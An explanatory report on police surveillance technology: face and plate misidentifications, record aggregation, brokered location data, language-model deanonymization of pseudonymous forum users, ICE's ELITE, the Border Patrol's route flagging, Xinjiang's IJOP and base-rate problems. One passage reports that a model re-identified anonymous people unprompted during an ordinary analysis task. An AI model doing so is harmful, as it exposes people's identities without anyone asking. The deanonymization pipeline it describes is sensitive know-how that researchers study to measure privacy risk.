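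The ACLU, which represented another man wrongly arrested in Detroit, explains why a lineup is a poor check on a face recognition match. Police typically show the witness the match beside five "filler" photographs of other people. The software selected the match from a large gallery for its resemblance to the suspect, so it will probably look more like the suspect than the fillers do. A witness who picks it seems to confirm the match, but may only be noticing the same resemblance. The ACLU says this contributed to the arrests of Woodruff and two others in Detroit.

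Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a 12-year-old girl in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, some 300 miles from his home. The local sheriff's office had run surveillance footage through facial recognition and got a 93% match, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). The arrest came nine months after the incident, so no emergency excused a hurried check. The system used algorithms from IDEMIA, the vendor that now leads NIST's mugshot test, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports. The sheriff's office may well have been using an older version, but even an excellent algorithm will return a lookalike if the real offender isn't in the photo database.

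British police have made the same kind of mistake. They wrongfully arrested Alvi Choudhury for burglary after a facial recognition match, according to his lawyer's account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026).

A plate is much easier to check than a face, since an officer only has to compare a few characters. On 11 February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the plate of an SUV, and the officer who stopped it didn't notice the error, according to Carscoops. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes how police ordered a couple out at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The officers took several minutes to realise their mistake. In an earlier case, a plate reader misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, and none of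 the officers who stopped her had double-checked it, EFF reports.

The correct plate was on the car in front of these officers. But a stolen-car hit also gives an officer reason to think the driver may be dangerous, which makes it tempting to draw a gun before reading the plate.

The check can also fail when police have time to make it and the camera's own records contradict the match. San Diego police arrested Hugo Parra in November 2025 after a Flock camera flagged a car for a violent crime, and held him for nearly a month. The camera had recorded Parra's car five miles from the scene, according to *San Diego Jailed a Man for a Month* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN company's blog.

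Nobody knows how common such cases are. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States from facial recognition by March 2026, while the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* gives a higher number. Both counts must be small compared with the number of searches, but they are minimums, because police often don't have to disclose that they used the software. According to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post investigation of eight cases, police hadn't checked other evidence, including alibis, which are a useful test because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

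Detroit accepted stricter rules on facial recognition in a 2024 settlement, after three wrongful arrests. Its police now run 91% fewer facial recognition searches than in 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

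## Joining scattered records into an account of a life

Once software has recorded a passing car's license plate as text, a computer can match that sighting with every other sighting of the same car. Aggregation means joining separate records about the same person so that together they show more than each does alone. It differs from collection, which means making more records. A city that installs another hundred cameras collects more records, but it doesn't aggregate them until somebody compares one camera's records with another's.

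Aggregation also differs from inference, which is a guess that goes beyond the records. If plate readers record Ana's car outside a church on four Sundays, putting the four sightings in a list is aggregation. Concluding that Ana is religious is inference, and it could be wrong, since she may only go because she is paid to play the organ. An officer can check the list against the plate readers' photographs, but they don't show why she was there.

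### How a computer decides that two records belong together

The simplest way to join records is through a shared identifier, such as a license plate, passport number or phone number. The computer looks for records that contain the same string of characters. This works well unless somebody has mistyped the number, switched the plates or borrowed the car.

Many records have no unique identifier in common. A hospital bill and an old arrest report may share only a name, an address and a date of birth, perhaps with different spellings. Software then compares the records field by field, gives more weight to a match on a rare surname than on a common one, and scores how likely the records are to describe the same person.

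A probable match is less trustworthy when the database covers more people. Suppose one person in 5,000 has Ana's full name, and birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years. In a city of a million, about 200 people have her name, and the chance that any of the others shares her date of birth is under 1%. In the whole United States, about 68,000 people have her name, and two or three of them probably share her date of birth too. Matching records by name and date of birth can therefore work for a city but merge strangers' records in a national database, just as a larger face database contains more lookalikes.

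Matching times and places can also link records. If a phone and a car are repeatedly recorded in the same places at the same times, the phone probably belongs to someone in the car, even though no record mentions both. A single match is weak evidence, because many phones pass a busy junction every minute. But few of those phones will also be at the car's next location, and fewer still at the one after that.

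### Twelve sightings of Ana's car

Suppose cameras record Ana's car twelve times in September. Oakland's cameras seem to read the average vehicle about three times as often.

| Reads | When and where | What they suggest | Step at which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Parked on Alder Street around 2 a.m. on three nights, recorded by a patrol car | Her home | Joining reads by plate |
| 4 | Mill Road at about 8:14 and a bakery's staff car park at about 8:31, on two weekday mornings | Her workplace | Joining reads by plate, then checking a map |
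| 3 | The entrance to a kidney clinic at about 2 p.m. on three Thursdays | A medical condition | Joining reads by plate, then checking a map |
| 2 | A road by a lake on two Saturday evenings, with the same grey car a few seconds behind | A companion | Matching her reads with another car's |

Joining the reads by plate and listing them in time order shows the regular nights and Thursdays. A registration lookup then adds Ana's name and an address across town, where her mother lives. The reads are better evidence of where Ana sleeps than the registered address is.

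The computer finds the companion by searching for other plates that passed the same cameras within a few seconds of hers. Hundreds of cars may have done so once, but only the grey one did so on both Saturdays. A second registration lookup identifies its owner as Ben, who was not the subject of the search.

From here on, the detective is guessing. Ana probably lives on Alder Street and works at the bakery. But she may go to the clinic to drop off her father, and Ben may be her brother, or someone who goes to the same sailing club. The reads are much weaker evidence about her health and relationships than about her address and job.

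Records can also cover much more than a month. In June 2026 plaintiffs sued the police of Westchester County, north of New York City, over a network of at least 575 cameras. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Umemoto v. Westchester County Police Department*, the police keep the records for at least two years, long enough to compile drivers' "movements, routines, and associations". At twelve reads a month, Ana would have 288 entries after two years.

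### Four places and times

A police force or company might try to protect Ana by replacing her license plate number with a random code. The data would still show her movements, which may be enough to identify her.

In a 2013 study, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested how many places and times it takes to single out one person in the phone records of 1.5 million people. The records had no names, only the hour of each call or text and the mast that carried it. The researchers picked random pairs of place and hour from one person's record and counted how many other people's records contained the same pairs. Four pairs were enough to single out 95% of people.

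To name someone from four points, an observer has to know those points from another source, such as posts with a location attached or having seen the person, so that result does not mean the researchers could name 95% of people. Getting this outside information can be surprisingly easy. New York once released taxi records with coded cab numbers, and *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how people cracked the code and traced celebrities' rides using paparazzi photographs, which often showed the cab's number.

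Critics objected that 1.5 million people is a small dataset, and that more people should have overlapping movements in a population of 20 million. Khaled El Emam and colleagues, working from a related study of credit card records, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people at that scale. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the criticism in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. Among 200,000 of them, two points singled out 86%. El Emam's method predicted that this would drop to 30% in the full million, but the real figure was about 70%. The method underestimates how many people are unique because it assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person in the data.

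Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and one of the researchers was defending his own earlier work. They also calculated a lower bound that depends less on the model, of 22% with four points and 87% with five. The true share for four points could be well below 93%, but El Emam's 1% looks untenable. Results also vary from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent phone users in Shenzhen, China, and more points raised this only to about 80%.

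### Location data from ordinary apps

Police can buy phone location data from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, instead of requesting it from a phone company. The first public confirmation that US agencies were doing this came in February 2020, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought location data collected by ordinary apps, such as games and weather apps, to track immigrants.

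*Uncovering Webloc* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explains the two main ways the data leaves a phone. One is the advertising auction. When someone opens an app that shows ads, advertisers bid for the space in under a second, and the auction sends details about the user to dozens or hundreds of firms so they can decide what to bid. A firm can join the auction just to collect these details. The other is software that developers add to their apps, perhaps to measure use or earn money from ads, which can send the phone's location to the software's maker. One company that supplied the US military said it had software in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps and family safety apps, on 40 million phones.

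Apple and, to a lesser extent, Google have made it harder for apps to get a phone's location. Brokers have responded by concentrating on apps that need location data to function, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. Customs and Border Protection bought data of this kind to track people's movements, according to an internal government document reported in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026).

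Webloc, the product that Citizen Lab investigated, gives its customers records from up to 500 million devices, going back as much as three years. ICE uses it, as do the Texas state police and departments in Los Angeles, Dallas and Baltimore. The data is patchy, so a detective can't assume that someone missing from it wasn't there. Some locations are precise, while others are guesses from an internet address and may only be right about the city.

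Each phone appears under an advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the device from one app to the next. Many businesses link these codes to names, addresses and phone numbers, so the US Federal Trade Commission rejects the industry's long-standing claim that they are anonymous. Even without such a link, a detective could use the four points from Ana's plate reads to look for a phone that was near Mill Road, the bakery, the clinic and the lake when cameras read her car. If her apps had reported her location often enough, only one phone would probably fit, and its record would continue after she parked. CyberInsider reports that Webloc can already infer a phone user's home and workplace from repeated locations and link devices that move together.

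An agency that buys the data can get it without asking a judge. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation of the practice. It is hard to know how much agencies buy. US intelligence agencies published their first report on their purchases of commercial data in September 2026, but federal law enforcement agencies have no equivalent (Sherman, 2026, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*).

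### Naming the author of an anonymous account

Phone records are easy for a computer to compare because every entry has the same format. Forum posts have no fixed format, so until recently someone who wanted to identify an anonymous author had to read everything the author had written and follow up the clues. Language models can now do much of that work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people, misidentified 25, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

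They also built a system for matching profiles in bulk, which works in four steps:

1. A model reads a person's posts and extracts details such as their job, city and interests.
2. Software turns the details into an embedding, as it does with a face, and finds the most similar profiles.
3. A model compares the closest candidates and picks the best one.
4. The system rates its confidence in the match and gives no answer if the rating is too low.

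The researchers used it to search 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of them, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and probably writes more freely about work. When the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match the sets using only the films discussed, they matched just 2.8% of users at the same level of accuracy. At 90% accuracy, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a more realistic test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the model apparently identified 9 of 33, although the researchers had to judge whether it was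 right.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to repeat two famous cases in which people were identified from anonymous data. In one, a model had to find a person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers from two film ratings with slightly altered scores and dates. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, compared with 56% to 60% for a method that specialists had designed for the task. In the other, a model with web access identified 10 people from 40 anonymous search histories that AOL released in 2006. The researchers had picked histories that were rich in places, jobs and unusual interests, so this rate can't be assumed to apply to all AOL users.

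Models sometimes identify people without being asked to. In 20 invented cases, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to a named person 16 times while doing an ordinary analysis task. An instruction to respect privacy reduced these identifications but also made the model worse at the task.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones both teams used, so success rates are probably higher now. The models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but they do the work more cheaply. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under a pseudonym. At a few dollars per person, an agency could try to name every regular on a political forum, instead of only the one who had made a threat.

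### Platforms that do the joining

A detective who had to request each dataset separately would rarely consult most of them, so several police and immigration agencies use a platform that shows the records together on one screen.

New York's police and Microsoft launched one of the best known of these systems, the Domain Awareness System, across the city in 2012. By 2017 it held at least two billion license plate reads, 100 million summonses, 54 million emergency calls, 15 million complaints and 11 million arrest records, and was connected to thousands of cameras. Officers can search it from their phones. The police keep plate reads for at least five years, compared with 30 days in Oakland.

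Two New Yorkers sued the city over the system in October 2025. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that represents them, says the system now takes in tens of thousands of camera feeds. The complaint also lists biometric and social media surveillance, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Sued Over ‘Voyeuristic’ Police Surveillance System* (2025). These are allegations, but most of the older record types are well documented.

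Much of the data that New York's system joins came from the police, while ICE's platforms also draw on information that people gave to other parts of the government. Palantir, an American data analysis company, has long supplied ICE's case management system. In 2025 it won a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that Fortune (2026) describes as a way to track immigrants' movements. Palantir also makes ELITE, an app that helps deportation officers find people.

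ELITE maps potential targets, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. Some addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which EFF notes includes Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Someone who gave an address to get medical care may therefore have helped ICE find them. ICE also plans to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars for information it can feed into a Palantir platform, according to procurement records cited in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026).

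In practice, officers treat the confidence score as the likelihood that a person lives at an address. Skinner (2026), in *Repression as a service*, quotes an ICE official's testimony that officers would choose a denser area over a house with one pin and a likelihood of "like 10 percent" that the person lived there. Nobody outside the government knows whether addresses scored at 10% are correct one time in ten. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, say the public record doesn't establish ELITE's accuracy, exact data sources or safeguards.

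The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, describes ELITE much more narrowly. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* states that ELITE has operated since June 2025 and uses language models to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The department decided that ELITE is not "high-impact", a label that would bring stricter oversight, because it produces only tidied-up addresses, which officers check before acting. The inventory may describe only the AI component and leave out the map and dossiers around it. But even a tool that only supplied addresses could have a large effect, because officers need an address to arrest someone.

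*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the app comes as standard on deportation officers' phones, according to five ICE officials. Some officers who use it had not yet passed a background check.

### Does joining records add anything new?

A natural objection is that aggregation creates no new facts. Anyone may look at a car on a public road, and if police may lawfully make each of twelve records, reading them together seems no worse. Courts have debated a version of this question under the name "mosaic theory," which a later section covers.

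People around Ana already know much of what is in the account of her life. Her neighbours know where she sleeps, her colleagues know where she works, and the clinic's receptionist sees her come in on Thursdays. A detective who followed her for a month would have learned all of it and more, including whether she was the patient.

But no single one of the twelve records shows that Ana's car goes to a kidney clinic every Thursday. The police need three reads together to see that. If they deleted each read after seven days, they would almost never have more than one Thursday's visit, and a single visit could be a delivery or a wrong turning. The pattern was implicit in the records all along, as the objector can reply, but police can't act on it until somebody or something has found it.

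Joining records also changes who can know all the facts of Ana's life. The neighbours, the colleagues and the receptionist each know one part of it, and mostly have no reason to share what they know with each other. Coin Center, a group that works on cryptocurrency policy, accepts that an officer by the road may note down a number plate, but argues that a camera network turns such notes into "persistent, searchable, networked memory". An officer who searches the network's records can learn in a minute what previously only Ana, and perhaps Ben, knew in full.

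Joining records can also introduce errors. Suppose Ana lends her car every Thursday to her father, who has kidney disease. Every plate reading is accurate and every record is matched to the correct plate, yet the resulting account wrongly attributes his disease to Ana. A detective who followed the car would have seen her father get out.

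## Searching for patterns instead of named people

The detective who pieced together Ana's month started with her plate. Police can also search the same records without a suspect, by describing a place, an object or a kind of behaviour. The table below lists the kinds of search from oldest to newest.

| Search | Example | Can police do it with a traditional file? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a named person or a plate | What do we have on Ana? | Yes, if she has a file |
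| Reverse search by place and time | Which cars passed this streetlight between 8:00 and 8:30? | Only for people whom an officer or a witness noticed |
| Reverse search by description, in plain words | Which pictures show a white van with a ladder on the roof? | Only among people on file, by reading every card |
| Pattern search | Which cars drove to the border and back within a day? | No |
| Continuous watching | From now on, report every car that makes such a trip | No |

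A reverse search starts from a place, time or description and returns the people who fit it. A pattern search looks for a kind of behaviour, such as travelling a particular route, across everyone's records.

Bertillon cards listed identifying marks, so a clerk could search them without a name. By reading every card in a drawer, the clerk could find each man with a scar on his left hand, as long as police had arrested him before. But reading the cards would not have revealed which men often drove to the border overnight, because nobody had recorded those trips.

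Software that continuously scans for a pattern can pick out a car without a police search, before anyone has reported a crime or named a suspect. A hot-list alert is also automatic, but someone must first put the car's plate on the list.

### Starting from a place

A reverse search by place usually begins with a crime. Suppose someone burgles a house, and nearby cameras record 2,000 cars that evening, too many to investigate. A week later, cameras near a similar burglary across the city record another 2,000. Oakland's cameras detect about 1.45 million vehicles in a month, and if cars moved around a city of that size at random, only about three would appear on both lists by chance. Adding the list from a third burglary would probably leave only the burglar's car. But real cars don't move at random, so the detective may also find a delivery driver whose route covers all three streets.

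Police can search for phones in the same way. In a geofence search, they request data on every phone that was near a crime. One such search led to the Chatrie case, which a later section covers.

### Cars that travel together and unusual routes

The detective noticed Ben because his car twice passed a camera within a few seconds of Ana's. Software can make that comparison for every car at once, perhaps to find smugglers who send a scout car ahead of the one carrying drugs. It lists each pair of cars that pass a camera close together, counts the cameras and days the pair have in common, and reports the pairs with high counts.

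The count has to be high because coincidences are common. An Oakland camera reads a car every 14 seconds on average, so about four other cars pass within 30 seconds of each car. In a month, the city's 53 million reads would produce more than 100 million such pairs, nearly all of them meaningless. Requiring five or six shared cameras would remove most of these pairs, but it would still flag two nurses who live on the same street and work the same shifts.

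The simplest way to find suspicious routes is a fixed rule, such as reporting any car that visits the border region and returns within 24 hours. Software can also count how often drivers make each kind of trip and give the rarest trips the highest scores. If police have enough records of past smuggling runs, developers can train a model to score how closely a new trip resembles them. Only the trained model is built from records of actual smuggling runs. A rarity score measures only how unusual a trip is, so if Ana drove 300 miles to a funeral and came home the same night, her trip would probably score high.

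According to the ACLU of Maine, Flock sells a service that scans the movements of all the vehicles in its dataset and alerts police to those its algorithm flags as suspicious. The ACLU, which opposes the product, says Flock used to help police investigate their suspicions but now generates suspicions itself. The ACLU gives no figures for how often the alerts are right.

### Searching pictures in plain words

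Older software for searching pictures of cars relies on categories that developers chose in advance, such as make and colour. If they didn't include ladders, an officer can't search for a car carrying one. Newer software uses a model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. The model turns pictures and text into embeddings, which are the same kind of lists of numbers that face recognition uses. During training, developers adjust the model so that each picture's embedding is close to that of its caption and far from those of other captions.

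A search then takes three steps:

1. The software calculates an embedding for each picture a camera takes and stores it.
2. An officer types a description, and the model turns it into an embedding.
3. The software lists the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the description's.

The ACLU of Maine reports that Flock gives "landscaping trailer with a ladder" as an example of a search. It also reports that Flock is adding live video and 15-second clips to cameras that used to take only stills. The ACLU assumes that police could search for anything the cameras capture, including passengers and bystanders. This is reasonable unless Flock blocks such searches, because a model that can find a ladder can generally also find a headscarf or a slogan on a T-shirt.

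Police can also search months-old pictures for a detail that nobody cared about when the camera recorded it. As with a face search that has no threshold, some picture will always rank first, even if none is a good match.

### Language models as analysts

Witness statements, tips and case notes are mostly free text, so police once needed people to read them. A language model can now do this as an agent, using software tools and choosing its own next step. If a detective asks which unsolved burglaries resemble a new one, the model searches the reports, reads the results, extracts times and methods, and runs further searches based on what it finds. It then compares the accounts and writes a summary. A good human analyst works in much the same way but can't read 100,000 reports in a few days.

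There is less evidence about how agencies use such systems than about what the models can do. ICE's ELITE app uses language models for the narrower task of extracting addresses from documents. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites reports that the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence reports. The reports about Maven came out of investigations into an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Hussain notes that the extent of the model's use is unclear, so the reports aren't evidence that it contributed to the strike.

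In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. The users had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. ChatGPT mainly helped to build the tool, but according to Hussain, the users also had it analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

A model's summary may leave out the one sentence that clears someone, or treat two people with the same name as one person. An analyst can catch these errors by reading the original reports, but the summary is meant to save them from having to do that.

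### The Border Patrol's suspicious trips

In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, and stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border. In the morning he met a colleague there and drove with her to a business meeting. Sheriff's deputies later stopped him outside San Antonio, kept him by the road for more than an hour and searched his car, but found nothing. The US Border Patrol had asked them to make the stop, and its agents knew about the hotel and the colleague.

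*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how the Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers with plate readers. An algorithm flags cars whose starting point, destination or route seems suspicious. Staff can then inspect a flagged car's usual movements, which the agency calls a "pattern of life", and pass a tip to local police. The investigation drew on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents.

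The local officers find a traffic offence to justify the stop. They call this a "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stop, because it conceals the federal tip. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

Tau and Burke couldn't determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick return. They found that agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. They also obtained more than 70 pages of group chats in which agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips, sometimes based on little more than a quick trip to the border and back.

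The programme is now broader than first described. In 2017 Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, said it might hide plate readers in an area during an investigation and remove them afterwards. Some have become permanent, often disguised as the orange and yellow barrels used at roadworks. One was more than 120 miles from the Mexican border, and others were around Detroit. The Border Patrol also uses the Drug Enforcement Administration's plate-reader network and private ones. For a time, it had access to at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states, although Flock said in 2025 that it had paused its pilot programmes with Customs and Border Protection.

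In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop. Gutierrez Lugo was taking packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina towards Mexico. Officers found no contraband, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money came from customers who were used to paying that way. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash, truck and trailer. His employer estimates that the case cost $20,000 in legal fees. A courier's regular trips to the border can look like smuggling to an agent who knows only the route.

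It is hard to say how well the programme works. One former agent in California claimed to find contraband 85% of the time after learning which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector didn't know of any seizures based on patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, Babb said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing. These accounts may be compatible, since an experienced agent who picks only the most striking cases could do much better than a deputy who acts on every tip.

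Nobody outside the agency can check whether the travel patterns are a reliable sign of crime, because the number of people stopped is unknown and the agency works hard to keep the programme out of court. According to former officials, it has proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden readers. If a judge never learns that a travel pattern led to a stop, nobody has to show in court that the pattern is reliable.

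Customs and Border Protection says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework". Another former official compared the programme to the hunches agents have always formed about smugglers' cars and routes. The reasoning may well be similar, but an agent watching one road wouldn't have known where Schott spent the night.

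Schott's lawsuit over the stop was still pending in November 2025. After the investigation appeared, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency that such surveillance resembled that of "authoritarian regimes such as China", according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

### Xinjiang's list of suspicious behaviour

China's best-known system for pattern searches is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, in Xinjiang, a region in the far west where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. By 2019, the authorities were holding up to a million of them in political education camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considered credible.

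Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes a version from November 2017. The researchers learned what the app prompts officials to look for. They had no password and didn't connect to the central system, so they couldn't learn everything the platform does with the data.

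The process works roughly like this:

1. The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials add details from home visits, including people's height and blood type, and the data is linked to national identity numbers.
2. The central system looks for behaviour that it treats as abnormal.
3. It sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone.
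4. The official questions the person or their relatives, enters an explanation and reports whether police should investigate further.

If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, an official can choose from explanations such as renovation, new appliances or farming. A person with no explanation counts as suspicious. The system also checks whether the person buying petrol for a car is its registered owner.

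The app lists 36 types of people who deserve special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others have no obvious link to religion or crime, such as people who seldom use their front door. The list also includes people who have stopped using a smartphone, and officials investigate phones, cars and identity cards that go "off-grid". Trying to avoid surveillance can therefore attract police attention. Officials may also have to question someone merely because a family member got a new phone number.

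The platform also sends alerts to checkpoints. A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm while entering a shopping mall, about a week after his release. When he asked the police whether he should stay at home, they said yes. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, set off a mall alarm in 2019 by scanning her identity card outside her home police precinct.

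The technology seems to have been fairly crude. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform ran on simple rules, such as "if the driver isn't the car's owner, investigate", and couldn't tell how much it used more advanced analysis. The platform also depended on a lot of human labour, and one official lamented that colleagues' eyes were red from the work. Pattern searches can ruin lives without sophisticated AI if the state has enough data and enough officials willing to act on the results.

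Later leaks support this account. In 2019 ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published secret Chinese bulletins with guidance on using the platform day to day. The Intercept (2021) reported on a leaked police database containing millions of text messages, along with call and banking records. Police were using a plug-in device to download the contents of people's phones so often that the authorities worried about alienating the public.

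An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that American companies helped bring predictive policing to China. The Chinese company Landasoft sold IBM's i2 analysis software and then copied it to build a policing platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists, according to the AP's findings on MarketBeat. IBM said it had no record of i2 being sold to the Xinjiang police.

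Less is known about the platform today. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the American research group C4ADS, still describes it as centralising and processing data. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from the same group, uses government and corporate records to show that police are buying AI-enabled biometric technology in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The study covers more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

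Procurement records show what police bought, but not how well it works. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from across China and found that coordination between surveillance systems was "partial at best".

The authorities say the surveillance is for fighting terrorism, but Human Rights Watch found that this didn't appear to be a central goal. That affects what counts as a mistake. When the Border Patrol stops a suspected smuggler and finds no drugs, the suspicion was wrong. But if the authorities consider using WhatsApp suspicious in itself, a system that finds WhatsApp users is working as intended, and making it more accurate would only help the authorities find more of them.

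### Do patterns reveal offenders?

When police use a pattern to look for criminals, they need evidence that it separates criminals from everyone else. Jonas and Harper (2006) argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that police can't get this evidence for terrorism. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

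"Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining" (2006) supports following links from a known suspect, which it distinguishes from using statistics to find suspects in a large dataset. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials already knew that two of the future hijackers were connected to al-Qaeda. The hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent flyer number, so a determined investigation of those two might have led to others.

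Finding unknown terrorists by statistics is much harder than detecting card fraud because a model needs examples to learn from. Banks have thousands of known fraud cases every year. Jonas and Harper write that major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and that each was planned differently. Police could search for unusual behaviour instead, but almost everyone is unusual in some way, and a terrorist can try to act normally.

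Jonas and Harper also discuss a test that seems at first to contradict them. Just after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics that might suggest terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. He eventually produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. That is tens of thousands of times better than picking Americans at random. But the other 1,195 weren't hijackers, and Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how. Someone making the list a month earlier wouldn't have known which characteristics to choose.

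The other difficulty is the base rate, which is usually far lower in a pattern search than among people near a known crime. Suppose plate readers cover five million drivers, of whom 500 smuggle drugs. The software flags 80% of the smugglers and only 1% of everyone else:

- smugglers flagged: 500 × 80% = 400
- other drivers flagged: 4,999,500 × 1% = 49,995
- share of flags that are right: 400 ÷ 50,395 = 0.8%, or about one in 126

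With these invented but plausible numbers, the software could flag only about 70 innocent drivers, or one in 70,000, for 85% of its flags to be right, as the former Border Patrol agent claimed. For even one flag in ten to be right, it could flag no more than one innocent driver in 1,400. A programme that searched ten cars for every smuggler it caught would therefore be quite selective, but it would still search 3,600 innocent drivers to find 400 smugglers.

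Intelligence agencies have tried this kind of search anyway. According to Hussain, a US National Security Agency programme called SKYNET analysed the communications records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to be linked to terrorism. If the programme wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, it would produce about 55,000 false suspects.

### Screening air passengers

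The European Union runs a pattern search on air travellers. Airlines send each passenger's booking details, including names and payment information, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares these details with police databases and with criteria that officials set in advance. Staff must check each match before passing it to the police or border guards.

In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) estimate 500,000 false positives a year across the EU, assuming the system is 99.9% accurate. Nobody has published its real accuracy, which the authorities may keep secret, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

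The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that governments may not use the system to screen every flight within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat, and generally may not use self-learning software that changes its own criteria. The court relied on human review to catch mistakes and discrimination. Wernick and colleagues object that the court ignored the base rate. Even if the software treats every group equally, staff will have to examine a large number of innocent travellers and may wrongly confirm some matches.

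The public may not mind false positives very much. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. The estimate of 500,000 false positives implies about 500 million passengers a year, so a rate of 14.7% would mean more than 70 million false positives. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, but also that people may find it hard to take account of harm to others.

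### When better models and more data help

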